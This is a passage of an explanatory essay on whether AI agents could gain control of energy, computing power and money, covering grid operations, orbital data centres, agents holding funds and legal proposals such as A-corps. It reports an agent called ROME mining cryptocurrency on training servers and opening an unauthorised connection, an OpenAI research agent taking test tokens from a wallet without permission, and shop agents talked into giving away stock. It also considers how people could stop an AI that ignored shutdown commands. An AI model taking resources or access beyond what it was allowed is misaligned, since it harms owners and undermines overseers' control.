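Human operators matter most when the usual rules stop working. During a winter storm on 15 February 2021, so many Texas power plants failed that the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. After nine minutes at that level, more plants would have disconnected to avoid damage, and the whole grid might have collapsed. Operators at ERCOT, which runs the grid, ordered electricity companies to cut off customers, and the frequency recovered. But the operators had incomplete knowledge of what was being switched off, and some of the cuts hit equipment that supplied gas to power plants, which made the shortage worse.

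On 28 April 2025, voltage rose on the Spanish grid, generators disconnected one after another, and almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds, too quickly for people to intervene. Engineers worked until the early hours of the next morning to restore the grid piece by piece, using connections to neighbouring countries and hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power. An AI system would need authority to act alone to help in the first few seconds of such a failure, but restoration is slow enough that people could still check its plan before carrying it out.

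Manual control can also help operators recover from an intrusion. In December 2015, hackers took over control-room computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. Crews could take a grid back from an AI agent in the same way if it still had manual controls.

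In North America, mandatory standards require grid companies to put certified operators in charge of real-time decisions and to plan for the loss of a control centre. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes these standards and is now extending them to large computing sites. As of mid-October 2026, the draft rules covered sites of 50 megawatts or more connected to high-voltage lines, but still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators.

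Even when a rule keeps a person in the control room, that person may not understand what the software is doing. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, warns that reducing human oversight can leave people with a poorer understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect the grid. An expert quoted in Wilden's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (2026) thought most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. That is one person's judgment, but it matters because operators who can't explain a system's past decisions are badly placed to veto new ones. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that an audit of AI at New York utilities cited a risk in their "growing dependency". This is an early stage of the pattern that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

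Wilden reports that uneven results and a lack of auditable records are holding back wider use of AI at utilities. The IEA's survey of energy companies found that the largest barrier to adoption was a lack of digital skills. None of these obstacles looks permanent. A power company could make up for missing skills by buying a more capable AI agent, which would make it more dependent on AI.

### Fuel, repairs and spare parts

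Even an AI that could run every control room would need someone to maintain the equipment. Storms break lines, pumps leak, and trees grow into wires. After Hurricane Ida struck Louisiana in 2021, the electricity company Entergy replaced about 30,000 poles, a job that took more than 25,000 workers.

If everyone stopped working, power sources would fail at different speeds. A gas plant without stored fuel would stop soon after its pipeline did. Backup diesel generators commonly have fuel for one to three days. A nuclear reactor can run for 18 to 24 months between refuellings, but it needs a large staff throughout. Solar panels would last longest because they need no fuel and have few moving parts, although the electronics that connect them to the grid wear out sooner.

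The computers would fail gradually too. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faults in the chips and their memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days. If each fault had permanently disabled one chip, about 9% of the chips would have failed within a year at that rate, and half within a little over seven years. Many such faults are temporary, so the rate of permanent failure was probably lower. But a single broken cooling pump can stop thousands of healthy chips. Smith and colleagues assume that AI chips last five years on average, though that figure may partly reflect owners' wish to replace them with better ones.

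An AI cut off from people would therefore have limited time to replace their work with robots. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, and a humanoid robot using its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That rate is too low for long repairs. If a repair took 50 steps and the robot had a 96% chance of completing each, it would finish without a mistake only 13% of the time. A robot can retry when it drops a car part, but a mistake near a high-voltage cable could destroy the robot and the equipment.

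General-purpose language models are less reliable at this. When Artificial Analysis had them control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Repairing an electrical transformer in the rain would be much harder. But robots do not have to look or work like people. Electricity companies already use drones and four-legged robots to inspect equipment, and engineers could redesign power stations so that robots could replace whole modules instead of repairing them.

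The robots and everything they maintained would also need spare parts. The IEA lists shortages along the whole supply chain. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, a shortage of the memory used in AI chips should last until at least the end of 2027, and a few producers, notably in China, supply critical inputs for power electronics. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also lists transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines as bottlenecks. To operate without people, an AI would have to automate mines, chip factories and shipping as well as power stations.

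On present evidence, AI could not keep the power on for long without people. That gives people considerable bargaining power only if they would go on strike together, and most engineers would keep a hospital's electricity running no matter who controlled the grid.

### Data centres in orbit

Moving data centres into orbit would remove their need for fuel, land and a grid. A satellite that follows the line between day and night can stay in sunlight almost all the time. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to link solar-powered satellites carrying AI chips, with two prototypes due to launch by early 2027. Also in November 2025, the startup Starcloud put a satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip into orbit. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres.

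The hardware in orbit at that point was tiny compared with the plans. The computing equipment at New Carlisle can draw as much power as about 1.5 million H100s, at up to 700 watts each. A one-gigawatt data centre in orbit would need roughly three square kilometres of solar panels, if they turned a quarter of the sunlight into electricity, and about one square kilometre of radiators at room temperature, because radiation is the only lasting way to shed heat in a vacuum. Google estimated that launch prices would have to fall to around $200 a kilogram, which might happen by the mid-2030s, before the running costs could compare with those on the ground.

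Running an AI on satellites would change who could switch it off. Grid companies and pipeline operators could not cut its power, and engineers could not drive to the site and open a breaker. The satellites' owner could still send a shutdown command, unless the AI controlled the radio link, and a government could refuse to license further launches. If the AI ignored commands, people might have to jam its signals or destroy the satellites, which could scatter debris among other satellites. They could also wait for the satellites to wear out, since those in low orbit typically last only about five years and have no crew to repair them.

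## AI agents that hold money, computing power and legal rights today

An AI agent that controlled enough money could buy electricity, rent computers and pay people to maintain them. Some agents already spend money or trade cryptocurrency, but the sums are small, and the money legally belongs to a person or a company.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency miners run computers that help maintain a digital currency and receive new coins in return, so they can turn electricity and computing power into money without a customer or a bank account. While a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training an AI agent called ROME to write and run software, the agent began mining cryptocurrency on the team's computers without being told to.

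According to the team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder, but the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals. Their timing matched episodes in which ROME was running code, and the logs showed ROME starting the actions itself. ROME had also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer.

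This was seizure, because ROME used chips that its developers had provided for something else. In describing the incident, the developers don't say how many chips it used or for how long, what any coins were worth, or who could have spent them.

It is also unknown why ROME behaved this way. The developers call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training an agent by trial and error with access to software tools. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects the case with instrumental convergence. Oramas's *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* (2026) goes further, saying that ROME apparently worked out that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. The developers report no such reasoning. They say that the tasks did not require mining, which took computing power away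 from training.

ROME may instead have copied mining from its training data, which included computer sessions that the developers collected from online forums. People who break into servers often use them for mining. Trial-and-error training can also reinforce a useless action that happens to accompany a success. The best evidence that ROME had a plan would be that it kept the means to spend the coins, or bought more computing power with them.

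The developers responded by building training examples in which an agent has a similar opportunity to misbehave but acts safely. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that they also tightened ROME's restrictions.

A later case at OpenAI has a clearer motive. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal research model that was updating a cryptocurrency trading app on 26 June 2026. To test the app on a practice version of the Ethereum network, the model had to pay fees in test tokens. When it failed to get free ones, it used, without permission, a wallet that already held some. The tokens had little real value, but the model took them because its task required them, as the formal models would predict. However, taking enough to pay a fee is far from building up a reserve.

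### Budgets and wallets

Most agents that spend money use someone else's account. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user signs a digital "mandate" stating what an agent may buy and for how much. A seller can check the mandate before accepting payment. The agent chooses the product, but the user keeps the account and can cancel the agent's authority.

Anyone who knows the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the money in it, and no bank checks who is spending it. If only an agent knew the key, it would control the money, no matter who legally owned it. Agents can already use cryptocurrency to pay for the services they run on. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced x402, a payment system that lets programs buy online services, including computing time, without opening an account with the seller.

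The best-known agent with a fortune is probably Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey created in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and admirers sent it tokens that were soon worth millions of dollars on paper. But Ayrey kept control of the wallet, so the chatbot could not spend the money freely.

A trading bot called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger about $250,000 worth of its own tokens in February 2026 because of a software error, according to MEXC's *The AI That Went Rogue*. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, $250,000 would power the New Carlisle data centre for less than two and a half hours. The bot probably couldn't have sold the tokens for the full $250,000, because selling so many at once would have lowered their price.

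### Shops run by AI

Trials with real shops have shown that an agent can do most of the office work of a small business and still lose money. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model found suppliers, set prices and answered customers, while people stocked the shelves. It started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

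Many of its mistakes were easy to avoid. It did not accept a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

Anthropic later used newer models, gave the shopkeeper better tools and added a second agent as its "chief executive". The business then lost money much less often. But a version that The Wall Street Journal tried in its newsroom in late 2025 ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Reporters talked the shopkeeper into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation 5. They also forged board documents to strip the chief executive of its authority, and the agents accepted them.

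These agents controlled a budget but could not protect it from people who argued with them. Newer models do much better in simulated businesses, but the simulated customers are less inventive than a group of journalists. An agent managing a power company's money would also face people who forged documents, and those people would have much more to gain.

### Who owns what an agent earns

Axios reports that an agent built by Dan Botero, an engineer, decided without prompting to look for a job. If somebody had hired it, its wages would almost certainly have belonged to Botero. American law does not treat an AI system as a person, so it can't own money or sign a contract in its own right. Its earnings normally belong to whoever runs it, subject to that person's contracts with employers, customers and the company that supplies the model.

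Stolen money still belongs to the victim, so any coins that ROME mined probably belonged to the company whose chips it used. But if only ROME had access to the key needed to spend them, a court order would not have helped the company. Switching off the agent's computers might have destroyed the only copy of the key.

Creative work is an exception, because it may belong to nobody. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that American copyright law requires a human author. A company could sell a picture its agent made entirely by itself, but could not use copyright to stop others from copying it.

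### Companies with no human in charge

A company can own property and sign contracts, so an agent that ran one would hardly need legal rights of its own. Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are registered, requires directors to be human. In Britain, every company must have at least one human director. But a human director who signed whatever an agent drafted would satisfy either rule while leaving the agent in control.

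The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a limited liability company (LLC) might need no people at all. Someone could found an LLC, write into its rules that it must do whatever a program decides, and then leave, so that the program controls a company nobody owns. Many US states dissolve an LLC after 90 days without a member, but Bayern suggests that two LLCs could get around this by owning each other. The idea is largely untested in court, and a state could block it by changing its law.

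Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise "decentralised autonomous organisations", which make decisions through software. These laws suit groups of people who vote online, but they allow software to do part of a manager's job.

Some companies have given AI systems senior job titles. In 2022, the Chinese games company NetDragon named an AI system called Tang Yu chief executive of a subsidiary. Such appointments are mostly publicity, but Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions robot chief executives among the reasons for a bill to exclude AI from the legal meaning of "person".

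### Laws against AI ownership and personhood

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine US states that had passed or introduced such measures by June 2026. It listed Tennessee's bill as pending, but according to FastDemocracy it had become law in April, after the state House voted 93 to 2 for it.

| State | What the measure does | Status |
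|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Reserves legal personhood for human beings, excluding AI | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Denies AI legal personhood | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Bars courts and government bodies from recognising AI as a person | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, software and machines from the meaning of "person" | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Would deny AI legal personhood | Passed the House in 2026, stalled in the Senate |
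| Missouri | Would bar AI from owning property or managing a company | Did not pass in 2026 |
| Ohio | Would bar AI from owning property or managing a company | Still pending in June 2026 |
| South Carolina and Washington | Would deny legal personhood to AI and other nonhuman things | Not law as of June 2026 |
| Kentucky | Would confirm that AI is not a person | Announced in September 2026 |

Oklahoma's bill passed the House by 94 votes to 2 but went no further, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, hopes to revive some of its ideas. Ungovr's *Missouri* reports that the only AI measure to pass that state's legislature in 2026 was a ban on advertising AI as a therapist. The Kentucky proposal would also prevent people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law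 would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

The main practical concern among supporters of the laws is that companies will blame their software for harm. Critics object that the laws settle a scientific question permanently. The Regulatory Review proposes that the laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. The Nonhuman Rights Project, a campaign group, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it interferes with the courts' powers. The case was still pending in June.

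The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is unusually detailed about property. Under the bill, the law would not recognise AI systems as capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to" property. Their assets would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating them. Those could be three different companies, and the bill does not specify which has the best claim. It would also void any appointment of an AI system as a director or manager.

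A ban on AI ownership would have little effect on most of the ways agents could gain control of energy. Neoen, for example, owns the Hornsdale battery, but software decides when to trade its power. A human manager could also approve every decision an agent made without breaking Ohio's rule. These measures mostly determine who is named on the contract, whereas Korinek's proposal to reserve some property for people would limit how much energy AI agents could use.

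Ohio's bill would require owners to oversee any AI system that could affect people's welfare or safety, and owners who failed to do so could be liable for negligence. That would give a power company a financial reason to keep staff who understand what its agent is doing.

### Giving each agent a company

Arbel and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach to Ohio's. They propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people would own but AI agents would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued.

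The proposal is meant to identify which people or programs are responsible when AI agents cause harm. Suppose you ask an agent to speed up your home internet. It makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because some of these programs connected your home to a defence contractor's network. Many of them no longer exist, and the rest deny responsibility. The authorities need to know which person was in charge, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity. If no person could have prevented the harm, the authorities also need to know which programs were pursuing the same goal, so that they can penalise the right ones. The paper calls this "thick" identity.

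Each A-corp would have a secret digital key, which its owner would give to a managing agent. The manager could give other agents limited authority, for example to spend up to $100 or read certain files. A public registry would list the human owner and let a bank check an agent's authority in a fraction of a second. Anything an agent did with a valid key would legally be an act of the A-corp, even if the manager had chosen that agent badly.

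The argument then uses instrumental convergence to explain how courts could influence AI agents. If an A-corp were an agent's only lawful way to hold money, energy and the computing power it runs on, a court could penalize the agent by taking some of these resources away. The manager would have a reason to obey the law, and to lend its key only to agents that shared its goal. A-corps whose managers chose badly would waste their resources and go bankrupt. The surviving A-corps would tend to act like single agents with consistent goals, even if nobody could identify the goals inside the models.

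The threat of a fine works only if the A-corp has enough to lose. Suppose it could make a gain of g by breaking the law, a court would catch it with probability p, the fine is F, and the A-corp's assets are worth W. If it cares only about money and keeps the gain either way, the fine deters it only when

p × min(F, W) > g

For example, if an agent could make $100,000 by manipulating an electricity market and had a 20% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $500,000 to deter it. If the A-corp had only $300,000, its expected loss could never exceed $60,000, so no fine would be a sufficient deterrent. Arbel and colleagues would let courts pursue the owners of an A-corp that had too little capital. That would give owners a reason to supervise it or to leave more money in it.

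Fines would also not deter an agent that does not respond to consequences. If ROME mined cryptocurrency because it had learned a bad habit, the threat of a fine would not have stopped it.

Another difficulty is that an agent could escape and operate without an A-corp. Arbel and colleagues expect such an agent to have trouble buying computing power, because sellers would prefer a customer they could sue. But some sellers would rather not know who their customers are, so the proposal would eventually require agents to register and businesses to check their credentials. This might stop an escaped agent from renting computers, but it would not stop it from stealing computing power, as ROME did.

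### Wealth that AI could gather lawfully

A successful A-corp would grow richer, and thousands of them might eventually own much of the economy. Their human owners would legally own that wealth too, and could take all the profits or close the companies. But Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might let a well-performing agent spend some of the company's money on its own goals, as a kind of salary. The agent could then legally build up resources, with its owner's consent, for purposes that no person had chosen.

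Defenders of A-corps argue that without them, the profits from automation might go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and share the revenue. Taxes might reduce AI agents' work less than they reduce people's, because agents may have no use for leisure. Voters could also ban A-corps from critical industries, or let them grow only if they had good records.

Taxes would have to be high to stop A-corps from owning a growing share of the economy. An A-corp that started with $1 million, earned 10% a year and reinvested everything would have about $117 million after 50 years. If the government took half of its earnings each year, it would still have about $11.5 million. An economy growing by 2% a year would be only 2.7 times as large after 50 years, so even the taxed A-corp's share would be about four times what it was at the start. A government could set a higher rate, but this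 would work only while the government was willing and able to collect the tax.

Arbel and colleagues also expect many A-corps to restrain one another, since those that profit from trade would have a reason to act against any A-corp that threatened it. Hadfield and Koh give reasons to doubt that there would be many. Human companies stop growing partly because people share information slowly and need supervision. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and a company can copy an improvement in one agent to all the others. Hadfield and Koh discuss a model in which falling coordination costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms active in many industries. Such firms would not necessarily charge higher prices, but a few of them could control most of the energy.

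Humans who owned an A-corp would not necessarily control it. The East India Company's directors in London had trouble controlling their company when reports took months to reach them. An A-corp's owners could get reports within seconds, but an agent might make thousands of decisions before they had read the first report.

### Registers, records and licences

Hadfield and Koh argue that markets depend on institutions that people built for people, and that an economy of AI agents would need its own. One such institution is a system for registering identity. In ancient Athens, a man had to be registered as a citizen before he could own land or use the courts. Companies now have to register before they can sue, but AI agents have no equivalent system.

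One solution is to make a registered person or company liable for everything an agent does. This is simple, but the law rarely holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, and someone who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" may have no idea how it will do so. The alternative is to let people sue the agents themselves, which would require agents to have assets that a court could seize. A-corps combine the two approaches, because they have both human owners and their own assets.

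Records of past behaviour could also keep agents honest, since nobody would want to trade with one that had a history of breaking contracts. Hadfield and Koh point out, however, that a permanent record might exclude an agent forever because of one accident, while a record that agents could erase or falsify would be worthless. If agents could sell their records to one another, a dishonest one could buy a good reputation.

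They also suggest licences for agents that work in fields such as law, finance and critical infrastructure, much as governments license doctors. For electricity, a regulator could require an agent to pass tests in a simulated grid before a utility let it control a real one. Unlike a human engineer, though, a licensed agent could become a different system overnight if the utility replaced the model behind it. The regulator would have to decide how large a change required a new test, and would need a way to find out about changes.
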